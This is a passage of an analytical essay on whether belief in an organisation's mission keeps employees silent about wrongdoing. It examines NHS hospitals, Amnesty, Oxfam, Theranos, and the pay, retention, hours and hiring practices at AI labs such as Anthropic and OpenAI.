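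The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Training and regulation of managers* says that the NHS has so many statements of mission, values and vision that "it is easy to lose sight of what a hospital is for". It describes that purpose simply as diagnosing patients accurately, treating them effectively and caring for them with kindness and respect, with safety as a basic requirement. A doctor can hold a manager to this purpose more easily than to a broad vision that also covers finance and the hospital's standing in the community.

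The best evidence against blaming the mission for silence comes from Mid Cheshire, a nearby trust. A doctor who had worked in senior posts there told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) that its culture had been the most open and positive of her career, in stark contrast to her experience elsewhere. This is one person's memory, but both trusts existed to treat patients under the same national rules, so something other than the purpose of the work must explain any difference in openness.

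### Amnesty International

Charity staff depend more than hospital staff on their organisation's reputation, because donors and governments can ignore a charity they no longer respect. Some employees of Amnesty International, which campaigns for human rights, said they kept quiet for the sake of the cause.

After two people who worked for Amnesty took their own lives in 2018, the charity hired the KonTerra Group, a staff-welfare consultancy, to review how it treated its employees. One had left a note citing pressure at work. A separate review found no evidence that work had played a part in the other death. The resulting *Amnesty International Staff Wellbeing Review* (Avula, McKay and Galland, 2019) draws on a survey of Amnesty's international headquarters and regional offices, which 475 of 680 staff answered, and on interviews with 75 people, most of them current staff.

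In the survey, 39% said that working at Amnesty had directly caused them mental or physical health problems, 47% said it had not, and 14% were unsure. Even if nobody who ignored the survey had such problems, the share would be about 27% of all staff. The five main sources of stress overall all concerned workload and management. The distressing material that human rights researchers have to read and watch was mostly not the cause, though almost 20% of staff named it among their own five main sources of stress.

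Avula and colleagues describe three ways in which belief in the mission made this worse:

- **Sacrifice:** One employee spoke of a "martyrdom culture" that encouraged people to give up their own wellbeing because the work was so important.
- **Dismissal of complaints:** Many staff believed that some managers used the mission as a reason not to deal with their concerns, on the grounds that they should be grateful to work there.
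- **Staying and keeping quiet:** Many people did not want to leave, or felt they couldn't, even when managers bullied them. The reviewers thought that this tacitly condoned the bullying.

One Amnesty employee said staff wanted justice for how the organisation had treated them but did not want to damage its reputation or its work, so "many committed individuals have remained silent" and put up with misconduct. Of all the cases in these organisations, this is the closest to the worry that a safety mission keeps AI lab staff from speaking out. A guarantee against retaliation would not have removed the employee's reason for silence, because that reason was not fear of dismissal.

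The silence is less well documented than the stress. The survey covered health and working conditions, while the accounts of silence come from interviews and emails. Amnesty's oversight committee suggested the first interviewees, those interviewees recommended others, and some people volunteered. This is a reasonable way to find out what can go wrong, but it can't show how many employees kept quiet or how many did so for the cause.

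Staff at Amnesty did object. The reviewers described a "culture of criticism and blame" and a hostile divide between staff and leaders, and they recommended changing both. Interviewees had called the place toxic as far back as the 1990s, and a recent plan to move work from London to regional offices had made relations much worse. Many staff agreed with the aim of the move but thought managers had consulted them only for show. Any employer can cause resentment by restructuring that way, so the mission may better explain why people stayed and kept the quarrel private than why they quarrelled.

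The reviewers also warned that governments and other opponents would use evidence of hypocrisy to dismiss Amnesty's work, according to The Irish Times' *‘Widespread bullying’ of staff identified at Amnesty International*. An employee who fears such damage may decide either to hide a fault or to get it fixed before someone else exposes it. Seven senior managers resigned after the review, as Quartz's *Seven bosses resign after review of Amnesty’s toxic workplace culture* reports, but only once the problems were public.

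### Oxfam

Amnesty's staff kept quiet mainly about their own mistreatment. At Oxfam GB, a British anti-poverty charity, the people at risk included those it was meant to help.

In 2011, Oxfam found that some of the staff it had sent to Haiti after the 2010 earthquake had paid for sex. It dismissed four people and let three resign, including the head of its operation there. Oxfam announced that there had been misconduct but did not say it was sexual. The Times revealed the sexual misconduct in February 2018.

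In June 2019, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, published the results of its own inquiry into Oxfam. It found mismanagement and gave the charity an official warning. In the Commission's view, Oxfam had not done enough to look into allegations that its staff had abused girls of 12 or 13, and a wish to protect its reputation and donor relationships had at times influenced what it disclosed. Managers had also failed to heed warnings, some from Oxfam's own staff, that the charity was not doing enough to keep people safe.

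Mark Goldring, Oxfam's chief executive when the story broke, had not been in charge in 2011. He told a committee of MPs that he thought the charity had acted in good faith, trying to balance openness against protecting its work in Haiti. If he was right, Oxfam withheld the details partly for the sake of its mission. Its fear of harm had some basis, since about 7,000 regular donors cancelled their payments within days of the story in The Times. But a company would also have worried about losing customers, and an organisation has good reason to describe its self-interest as concern for the people it serves.

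Goldring's account suggests that disclosure would have harmed Oxfam's beneficiaries, but some staff thought it would protect them. Helen Evans, who ran Oxfam's safeguarding team from 2012 to 2015, pressed her managers for more resources to deal with sexual abuse. When she thought they were not taking the problem seriously enough, she went to the Charity Commission, and in 2018 she described her experience on television.

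### The NGO halo effect

Isabel de Bruin Cardoso, Allison Russell, Muel Kaptein and Lucas Meijs propose the NGO (non-governmental organisation) halo effect to explain why organisations that do good sometimes behave badly. In *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2024), they argue that people can come to glorify an organisation's mission, morals and members, and that each kind of glorification can excuse misconduct in a different way.

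Glorifying an organisation's mission leads to moral justification. For example, an aid manager may ignore a colleague's bullying because removing him would slow food deliveries to hungry people. People who glorify the organisation's morals may feel morally superior and think they don't need rules written for less principled organisations. Glorifying its members leads to moral naivety, the assumption that good people wouldn't behave badly. A manager who assumes this may skip a new employee's reference checks or disbelieve the first complaint about him.

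Naivety is particularly relevant to employees speaking up because a naive manager doesn't believe the person who reports a problem, even if she has no bad motives. Moral licensing, by contrast, makes people feel entitled to do something wrong. Similarly to the naive manager, people in the University of Kent's research were less willing to accept criticism of workers they saw as heroic.

The claim rests on interviews with people who had worked in NGOs. Interviews are a good way to find out how people excuse misconduct, and the three mechanisms are specific enough for others to test. But people who explain misconduct after the event may choose the most respectable reason, such as devotion to the cause rather than fear of their boss. Businesses can also tolerate misconduct, for example when a salesman who bullies colleagues brings in a lot of money. The study had no comparison group of similar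 people in businesses, so it can't show that misconduct or silence is more common where people believe in a mission.

All three mechanisms could operate in an AI lab. For example, colleagues who know that a manager left a well-paid job because he feared a catastrophe may find it hard to believe that he cut short a safety test. So far, though, this is inferred from charities.

### Silence where there is no cause

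In a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of looking like a troublemaker or a complainer. Others expected that speaking up would make no difference or would damage a relationship. The sample is small, but it shows that people stay silent at work even when they aren't serving a noble cause.

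| Case | Explanation with the best support | What the mission may have added |
|---|---|---|
| Mid Staffordshire | Targets, finances and threats from colleagues | Little that anyone has shown |
| Countess of Chester | Concern for reputation, and distrust between managers and doctors | A respectable reason to protect the hospital's name |
| Amnesty | Workload, poor management and a badly handled restructuring | A reason to stay and keep complaints private |
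| Oxfam | Concern for reputation and donors | A belief that disclosure would harm people in need |

Only the last two cases include direct testimony that someone withheld information for the good of the cause. In both, the organisation needed outsiders' respect to do its work, and people feared that publicity would damage it. This fear appears much less in the hospital cases, perhaps because patients will go to their local hospital whatever they think of it. A lab is like the charities in this respect if its staff believe it needs public trust to influence governments and rivals.

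To isolate the mission's effect, researchers would have to compare people who have similar bosses, contracts and workloads but believe in the cause to different degrees. Dungan and colleagues' analysis of a survey of US federal employees comes closest. Its results suggest that care for beneficiaries and attachment to the organisation that serves them, both of which many people at a hospital or charity feel, may have opposite effects on whether someone reports wrongdoing.

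### What increased reporting

The Freedom to Speak Up Review proposed, as one of its main measures, that every NHS trust have a guardian outside the usual chain of command to whom any employee can take a concern. Staff raised about 7,000 cases with guardians in the year to March 2018, and more than 32,000 in the year to March 2024. The NHS's mission did not change in those years, so something else must explain the increase. The simplest explanation is that more staff knew they could take concerns to a guardian.

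The increase could also mean that more was going wrong. Amy Edmondson's 1996 comparison of eight hospital units shows why counts of reports are hard to interpret. Units with better leadership and working relationships recorded more drug errors, and she concluded that this was probably because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes, not because they made more of them. Similarly, a lab with no safety complaints may be very safe, or its staff may not be reporting problems.

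The guardians have not made staff feel much safer across the NHS as a whole. In 2013, 72% of staff were confident that it was safe to raise a concern, and in 2025, 71% said they would feel secure raising one about unsafe care. The two surveys may not have asked the same question, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a large improvement. The National Guardian's Office, which is responsible for the guardians, asked in *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) whether progress had plateaued. It argued that encouraging people to speak is not enough, and that leaders should face consequences if they ignore what they hear. The government has since decided to abolish the office (Picker, *NHS staff report increasing pressure*).

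Managers' everyday behaviour seems to matter as well. In 2006, Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson published a survey of 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units, the same kind of unit as the one in Chester. Doctors generally felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The gap was smaller in units whose leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions. All the units had the same purpose, so purpose can't explain the difference between them, though a survey can't prove that the leaders' behaviour caused it.

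The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations* proposes a protocol for managers who hear a suspicion that a colleague has deliberately harmed a patient. If the suspicion was raised in good faith, the manager would have to act on it immediately, even if the manager did not believe it or the person raising it was unsure. Managers could set aside only concerns that were obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record that judgement. The rule would get round the naivety that de Bruin Cardoso and colleagues describe, because a manager's faith in a colleague's goodness would no longer decide whether anyone investigated. It could also put innocent people through painful investigations, and no hospital has yet tested whether it would make staff more willing to speak.

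## Theranos and the effect of equity on whistleblowing

Theranos, a Californian start-up that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, could not do what it promised, whereas hospitals and charities mostly do what their missions describe, even when they fail some of the people they serve. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021), Theranos's stated mission was to revolutionise medical laboratory testing. Its Edison device was supposed to run clinical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Theranos began offering tests to patients at Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013.

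Separate juries later convicted Holmes and her deputy, Sunny Balwani, of deceiving investors into believing that Theranos had "a revolutionary market-ready product", in the words of a government court filing (United States, 2023). Holmes received a 135-month sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Two junior employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, helped expose Theranos. Cheung testified at Holmes's trial, and prosecutors showed the jury company emails, so the evidence of how leaders responded to staff who raised concerns is unusually good. Prosecutors never called Shultz to testify, and his account comes mainly from interviews.

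### What Shultz and Cheung saw and whom they told

The mission attracted both Shultz and Cheung. Shultz was a Stanford biology student when he met Holmes in 2011 at the home of his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. He recalls in NPR's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022) that she "instantly sucked me into her vision" and that he asked her for an internship. Cheung joined in 2013, soon after graduating from Berkeley, and felt "star struck" around Holmes, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*.

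A laboratory checks a machine by running samples with known results, and should not use the machine on patients if it fails. In November 2013, a month after she started, Cheung told colleagues that an Edison was failing these checks for vitamin D. An employee then left out some of the data so that the device appeared to pass, and the lab ran a patient's sample on it.

Cheung testified that this happened often and that the lab had no rule for deciding which results were outliers. Without a rule, almost any device can pass. Suppose the right answer is 30 and a device gives 12, 17, 29 and 31. The average is about 22, but deleting the two lowest results raises it to exactly 30.

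Shultz looked inside an Edison and concluded that he could do all its work by hand with a pipette. He also found that Theranos ran its quality audits on ordinary commercial equipment instead of the Edison. On 11 April 2014 he emailed Holmes to complain that the company had doctored research and ignored failed checks, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. Longreads (2016) reports that he also complained anonymously that year to New York officials who ran a testing programme Theranos took part in.

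Cheung took her concerns to Balwani the same month. She and Shultz also explained the problems to George Shultz over dinner. He did not believe his grandson, because Holmes had assured him that Theranos went beyond every regulatory standard.

Cheung resigned in April 2014 after about six months, and Shultz left after eight. Shultz's parents had advised him to leave quietly and get on with his life. If he and Cheung had done that, Theranos could have replaced them and carried on. Instead, both spoke to John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter, and in 2015 Cheung also went to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates laboratories.

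According to a letter from CMS, a December 2015 inspection found failings that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016) explains that the term means a lab's failings have caused serious injury or death or are likely to. The inspection came about 20 months after Cheung resigned. Theranos eventually voided every result from its own machines and closed its labs.

### How Theranos answered its critics

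| What the critics did | How leaders responded | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung reported failed checks (November 2013) | Balwani called the performance "beyond unacceptable", and Holmes asked how fast they could resolve the issue | Demand for results |
| Shultz emailed Holmes (April 2014) | Balwani belittled his mathematics and his knowledge of laboratory science | Ridicule |
| Cheung went to Balwani (April 2014) | He asked what qualified her to raise concerns and whether she wanted to work there | Rank, and a hint of dismissal |
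| Both spoke to a reporter | Lawyers and private investigators pursued them | Legal threats |

None of these responses appealed to the mission. Courthouse News reports that Balwani told Cheung to process tests and leave the problems to better-qualified people, which a manager at any company might have said. Boing Boing's *Theranos's corporate culture was a nightmare* (2018) quotes a line saying that Holmes, visibly angry, once told a gathering of employees that she was building a religion. That remark did appeal to the mission, and it could easily have discouraged doubters. But she was speaking to a group, and the quotation doesn't connect the remark to Shultz, Cheung or any particular warning.

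The mission may have helped Theranos more with its board. George Shultz had recruited several of his eminent friends as directors, and Carreyrou told MIT Sloan that the board was mostly former diplomats and military people without medical expertise. They could understand the promise of painless blood tests much more easily than a failed vitamin D check. But George Shultz told his grandson that he trusted Holmes, not that the mission was too important to risk.

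Secrecy made it harder for anyone to see the whole problem. In an email chain among Ramamurthy, Rosendorff and colleagues (2014), later a trial exhibit, Balwani congratulated a team on a new way of calibrating some tests. He then ordered that nobody in the clinical lab except its director, Adam Rosendorff, was to learn how it worked unless they needed to know. Staff who had helped validate the method were to sign a trade secret document. Balwani said this was because of competition, and many honest companies protect their methods this way. But people who ran patients' samples without knowing how the machine arrived at its results would have struggled to tell a flawed method from a sound one.

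Managers may also hide problems because staff might report them. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes an economic model in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. If the rewards for reporting are very large, the manager doesn't tell the worker, and the defect goes unfixed.

The heaviest pressure came after Shultz and Cheung had left. A man waited in a car all day outside Cheung's new workplace to hand her a letter from David Boies, a well-known litigator. Bloomberg News' *Elizabeth Holmes' lawyer pokes at whistle-blower, delicately* (2021) reports that the letter accused her of stealing trade secrets and defaming Theranos. Shultz says that Holmes hired private investigators to follow him and that lawyers tried to intimidate him. According to the blog Prison Professors, Holmes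 testified that she had been worried about trade secrets and did not concede that the company had retaliated. She therefore justified the campaign on commercial grounds rather than by the good Theranos might do for patients.

The critics were the ones who expressed concern for patients. Shultz wanted to protect patients' health and his grandfather's reputation. Cheung testified that she went to the press as a last resort to reveal what was happening to patients' samples. According to Dark Daily, Rosendorff, who also became a source for Carreyrou, told the jury he had come to think the company cared more about publicity and fundraising than patient care. This fits the prediction that people who believe in an organisation's mission object when the organisation betrays it.

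The evidence also fits other explanations. Deleted data might appal anyone with laboratory training, whatever the company's mission, and witnesses have an obvious reason to mention patients rather than a grudge. Shultz and Cheung were also young and had spent only months at Theranos. Hirschman expected people to be slowest to admit an organisation's faults when they had sacrificed a great deal to join it, and these two had sacrificed very little. Colleagues who had given up established careers for Theranos may have found its faults harder to admit, but this is hard to check because people who said nothing seldom appear in court.

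### From a fraud to an honest company

Theranos shows that a good cause does not prevent dishonesty, that two recent graduates can see a danger that a famous board misses, and that raising a concern inside a company can fail at every level. It can't show how often any of this happens. The case is so well documented because the critics were right and prosecutors obtained the emails, whereas there is no trial when a worried employee turns out to be wrong.

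Cheung could also check the Edison's results against known ones. At an AI lab, an employee may fear that a model will behave dangerously in untested conditions, and a manager can honestly disagree. According to Courthouse News, Holmes's lawyers argued that Cheung saw only a small part of the company and that others were already fixing the errors. This argument was a poor defence of Theranos, but it would sometimes be true at an honest company.

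Some of the pressures at Theranos are more common than its fraud. Shultz, who now runs his own biotech start-up, told NPR that investors sometimes ask him to multiply any realistic revenue forecast by as much as ten. He said he could see how such an environment "could create an Elizabeth Holmes". Trade secret agreements and outside lawyers are also common in the technology industry, and they can deter employees from speaking out even when their employer has committed no fraud.

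### Stock options and silence

The testimony about Theranos concerns rank, secrecy and lawyers. Evidence on whether shares keep people quiet has to come from other companies.

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance. If the fixed price is $10 and the share rises to $25, the option is worth $15. If the share falls to $8, the option is worth nothing unless the price recovers. An employee who reveals that her company has inflated its profits will probably lower the share price, and so reduce the value of her own and her colleagues' options.

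*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether companies that misreport their accounts give ordinary employees more stock options, and whether those employees are then less likely to blow the whistle. The study covered 663 US companies that shareholders had sued over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. These companies accounted for 784 cases and 1,243 years of alleged violations, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). The study compared them with every other company in a database of executive pay.

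Call presented the figures below at a conference that ProMarket covered. They show the options granted to ordinary employees as a percentage of all the company's shares.

| Companies | Options granted |
|---|---|
| No alleged misreporting | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies, before it began | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, while it lasted | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, afterwards | 1.67% |
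| While it lasted, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| While it lasted, where no employee did | 2.44% |

Companies without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than companies with one. The two figures behind this comparison are both below 2.49%, so they must come from a slightly different set of cases. The options that employees had already built up showed a similar gap, covering 6.14% of the shares at companies without a whistleblower and 3.47% at companies with one, according to the lawyer Posner (2016).

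This doesn't prove that the options caused the silence. Nearly two-thirds of the gap between misreporting companies and other companies existed before the misreporting began. Fast-growing technology companies, for example, may both grant many options and attract many lawsuits. Inflated accounts could also make employees too optimistic about the share price, which would make options a cheap way to pay them even if no manager is thinking about whistleblowers.

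Morris (2017) adds in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud* that only about 10% of the companies had a whistleblower, so the comparison depends on a few dozen firms. The data also leave out companies that were never sued because they had bought their employees' silence. Call and colleagues described their evidence as "circumstantial", and Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found it puzzling in several respects.

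Later research suggests that the form of pay matters more than the amount. Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022) studied detailed pay data for the accounting staff who help prepare companies' financial reports. Companies that paid these staff well tended to produce better reports, but reports tended to be worse where staff pay depended on results. In *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that companies that increased ordinary employees' stock options also did more to make their profits look better. These companies changed how they ran the business rather than adjusting the accounts. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company closely.

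Call and colleagues could not examine vesting, the process by which promised shares become the employee's own. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson did so in an experiment described in a draft paper, *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*. They asked 211 people whether they would report a fraud, varying how soon the participants' options would vest and whether the options were currently worth anything. Among people whose options were about to vest, those with valuable options were more willing to report than those with worthless ones. If options simply discouraged reporting, people with valuable options about to vest should have been the most reluctant.

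Some may have wanted to stop the fraud before it did more damage to the company. Others had a worse reason, since half of the participants who held stock options said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud, which would be illegal insider trading.

*Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) looked at shares that employees cannot sell until they vest. Whistleblowing was more likely with shorter vesting periods at private companies, but with longer ones at publicly traded companies. If that held for AI labs, long vesting periods would discourage whistleblowing at a private lab and encourage it at a publicly traded one, though one study is not much support for such a precise prediction.

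Equity could also cause resentment if most of it goes to the people at the top. *Skyrocketing CEO pay can lead to huge corporate culture problems* (Lazarus, 2025) reports research in which large pay gaps between chief executives and staff made employees less loyal and more willing to inform on their companies.

### An employee with unvested shares

Suppose an engineer owns 4,000 shares in her company, each worth $100. She has another 6,000 that have not vested, and she will lose those if the company dismisses her. She discovers that a product is less safe than the company claims. If this becomes public, the share price will fall by 20%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it will come out even if she says nothing, and a 50% chance that the company will find a pretext to dismiss her if she reveals it. The numbers are invented.

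| | Expected value of her shares |
|---|---|
| She says nothing | $940,000 |
| She discloses the fault and keeps her job for certain | $800,000 |
| She discloses the fault with a 50% risk of dismissal | $560,000 |

Disclosure costs her $380,000 on average. Of this, $240,000 comes from the risk of losing her unvested shares and $140,000 from the lower share price. A law that reliably prevented retaliation would remove the first cost but not the second.

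Vesting also gives her a reason to wait. If she stays quiet until only 1,000 shares remain unvested, and nothing else changes, disclosure will cost her $180,000 instead of $380,000. Customers would be using the unsafe product in the meantime. Waiting helps her less if the company keeps granting her new shares or can threaten to take back vested shares, as OpenAI did in its former exit agreements.

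Her shares affect internal complaints differently. If she persuades a manager to fix the fault before anyone outside hears of it, she removes the 30% chance that the share price falls, which is worth $60,000 to her. But a 10% risk that the manager has her dismissed would cancel that gain, because she would lose $600,000 in unvested shares. Whether equity encourages or discourages internal complaints can therefore depend on how much staff trust their managers.

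An AI lab employee who accepts the race argument and owns shares in the lab can have two reasons to raise concerns inside the company and say nothing outside it. An observer could not tell whether she was protecting humanity or her savings, and she might not be sure herself. Researchers could partly separate these motives by comparing colleagues who believe in the mission equally strongly but joined at different times. An engineer who joined a year before a lab's valuation rose sharply may have far more to lose than a colleague who joined a year later to do the same job.

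## Pay, hours and contract labour at AI labs

Anthropic pays its staff mostly in shares, so the date an engineer joined can matter more to her wealth than her salary. The average employee cost $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports from the same prospectus that equity made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion bill. The rest covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, or about $450,000 a year for each of 5,300 employees.

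The shares are now worth far more than they cost the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) valued the shares behind employees' options and stock awards at the $83 listing price, which came to an average of $43.9 million per worker before subtracting what staff must pay to exercise their options.

Holdings also vary widely around the average. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that an estimated 598 non-founder employees, about one in nine, hold more than $100 million each. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) that half the staff have been at Anthropic for less than about nine months. These employees joined when the shares were already expensive.

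OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a workforce of roughly 4,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). That is about 34 times what major technology companies typically awarded before going public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Some researchers and engineers also received one-off bonuses of several million dollars in August 2025, according to CTech.

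People on these terms are not underpaid by any ordinary standard. They could still be giving up pay if a rival with no safety mission would offer them more, but that is harder to check.

### Turning down higher offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made very large personal offers to researchers at other labs. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei refused to match them at Anthropic, saying this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that employees were staying anyway. The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* confirms that some people turned Meta down. But as many as ten of OpenAI's top researchers and model developers reportedly accepted, although OpenAI also has a safety mission.

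Refusing Meta was not necessarily a financial sacrifice. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed 14 months later. Even after allowing for new shares issued in between, someone who stayed with $10 million of stock probably ended up with several times that. She could not have known this would happen, but she may have hoped for it. An industry source told The Verge that a few hundred top people in the field are "post-money", meaning they could already afford to retire. If they turn down another fortune, that is weak evidence of how much an ordinary engineer would give up.

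Anthropic may pay no less than its rivals. The engineer Gergely Orosz said in an article by The Next Web that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab. That fits Besley and Ghatak's model, in which competition between employers with similar missions keeps pay up.

Retention figures partly support the idea that a mission keeps people, but less than the headlines suggest. The first column below comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025). The second comes from the company Zeki Data, whose figures appear in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

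| Company | Staff still there after two years | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

OpenAI also has a safety mission, but its two-year retention is only three points higher than Meta's, which suggests that the mission is not what keeps people. DeepMind's retention is close to Anthropic's, but some of its British staff have had contracts that restrict them from joining competitors. SignalFire credits Anthropic's result to autonomy, flexible working and an open intellectual culture. Its data come from LinkedIn profiles, and it had to count Meta as a whole company because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page.

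Anthropic's 80% retention rate also covers an unusual group, hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was small, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The rate may therefore show that committed people stay, but it can't show how the mission affects the thousands who have joined since.

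The ratios in the second column partly reflect growth. A lab that starts a year with 1,000 researchers, grows by 152% (Anthropic's average annual rate since 2022) and makes 22 hires for each departure loses about 72 people. A lab of the same size that grows by 97%, as OpenAI has, and makes 5.7 hires for each departure loses about 206. Losses at OpenAI's rates are still nearly three times as high, but Anthropic has more new recruits, who seldom leave before any of their shares vest.

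The evidence from people who change labs is also mixed. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly, so some of these engineers may have left for the same reason. Others may have wanted shares in a faster-growing company. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta, which does not recruit by promising to prevent catastrophe.

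DeepMind staff told Fortune that they or their colleagues were leaving because of rivals' cash, the prospect of shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This resembles the broken ideological promise Thompson and Bunderson described, though the promised mission here was open-ended science rather than safety.

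### Hours and burnout

Top researchers and executives at the biggest AI labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week, according to an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks* (JL, 2025). An employee on $450,000 who worked 90 hours a week for 50 weeks would still make $100 an hour before any shares, far more than a resident doctor's hourly pay of about $17.50. Long hours at a lab therefore don't mean low pay, but they can still damage people's health and judgement.

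PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* relays that many of the researchers compared their situation to war. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said they were "basically trying to speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". He called it the most interesting scientific question in the world, which is a reason to work late other than fear. Several people who had become multimillionaires said they had no time to enjoy the money.

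The Journal's account covers Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Former employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have also described working 70 to 90 hours a week, according to TweakTown. If companies with no safety mission work their researchers this hard, competition is enough to explain most of the hours. One former OpenAI employee described regular "crisis meetings", weekend work and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. TechSpot attributes the workload partly to the pace of the AI race. Interconnects' *Burning out* compares AI researchers with the Apple engineers who travelled constantly to China to set up production of consumer electronics, and whose marriages Apple ran programmes to save.

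This evidence consists of recollections that journalists collected from senior or former staff, and nobody has published measured hours for ordinary employees at each company. If the mission led Anthropic's staff to work five hours a week more than Meta's, interviews like these would not reveal it.

A belief that little time is left could lengthen hours in two ways. A safety researcher may think she has two or three years to solve a problem before AI systems become too powerful to correct, while her colleague may think he has the same time to get rich. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers see a narrowing window for earning large sums. Both would work through the weekend and might describe this as a critical moment in history, so their hours and stated reasons may not reveal their motives. Researchers could learn more by comparing safety teams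 with product teams inside one lab, where the owner and the competitive pressure are the same.

The clearest sign that the danger itself distresses people comes from outside the companies. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?") (이, 2026) cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had gone on leave or left because of mental health difficulties. These people study what the most capable models could do to society, and they have no product to launch and no financial stake in the result. They may also have too much work, because labs release models so quickly. But commercial pressure alone explains their burnout less well than it would explain burnout in an engineer at Meta.

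### Commitment as a condition of the job

OpenAI once based pay partly on belief in its mission. Karen Hao (2020), in *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, described an internal table of the company's expectations for each level of seniority. Its columns included engineering skill, research direction and culture. Under culture, junior staff had to understand and internalise the Charter, more senior staff had to make sure their teams' projects were consistent with it, and the most senior had to hold others to it.

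Such a rule could encourage dissent or suppress it. An engineer who thought a project broke the Charter could say objecting was part of her job. But her manager decided whether she had absorbed the mission well enough for a raise, and a manager who disagreed with her could conclude that she had misunderstood the mission.

Anthropic looks for commitment when it hires. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that every candidate has a culture interview, and that some have been asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Two former employees said the question was not previously part of the process, though candidates have mentioned it online since 2025. Amodei had reportedly begun to worry that new hires were joining for the money.

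The question is sensible because company stock gives people a financial reason to keep faults quiet, so a lab would do well to find people who care less about the share price. But it is easy to give the right answer to a hypothetical question, and *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching. One applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had honestly answered no and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". If interviewers mark candidates down for such honesty, they may select people who are good at sounding committed but who may be no more willing than others to bring a manager bad news.

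Anthropic does not negotiate pay, according to Axios. This may protect recruits who believe in its mission. In Burbano's experiments, applicants who read about an employer's good works asked for less money, so a company that bargained with each recruit could pay the keenest ones less than their colleagues. A fixed offer gives people who start the same job at the same time the same terms. A company could still set the whole scale lower, but Anthropic's pay shows no sign of that.

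Amodei also uses recruits to influence rivals. In the second of his essays on pacing the frontier, he explained that when candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says rivals who hear the same reason several times tend to copy the practice. If that works, staff who care about safety have some influence over the whole industry when they choose an employer, but they lose most of it once they accept an offer.

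### Giving the shares away

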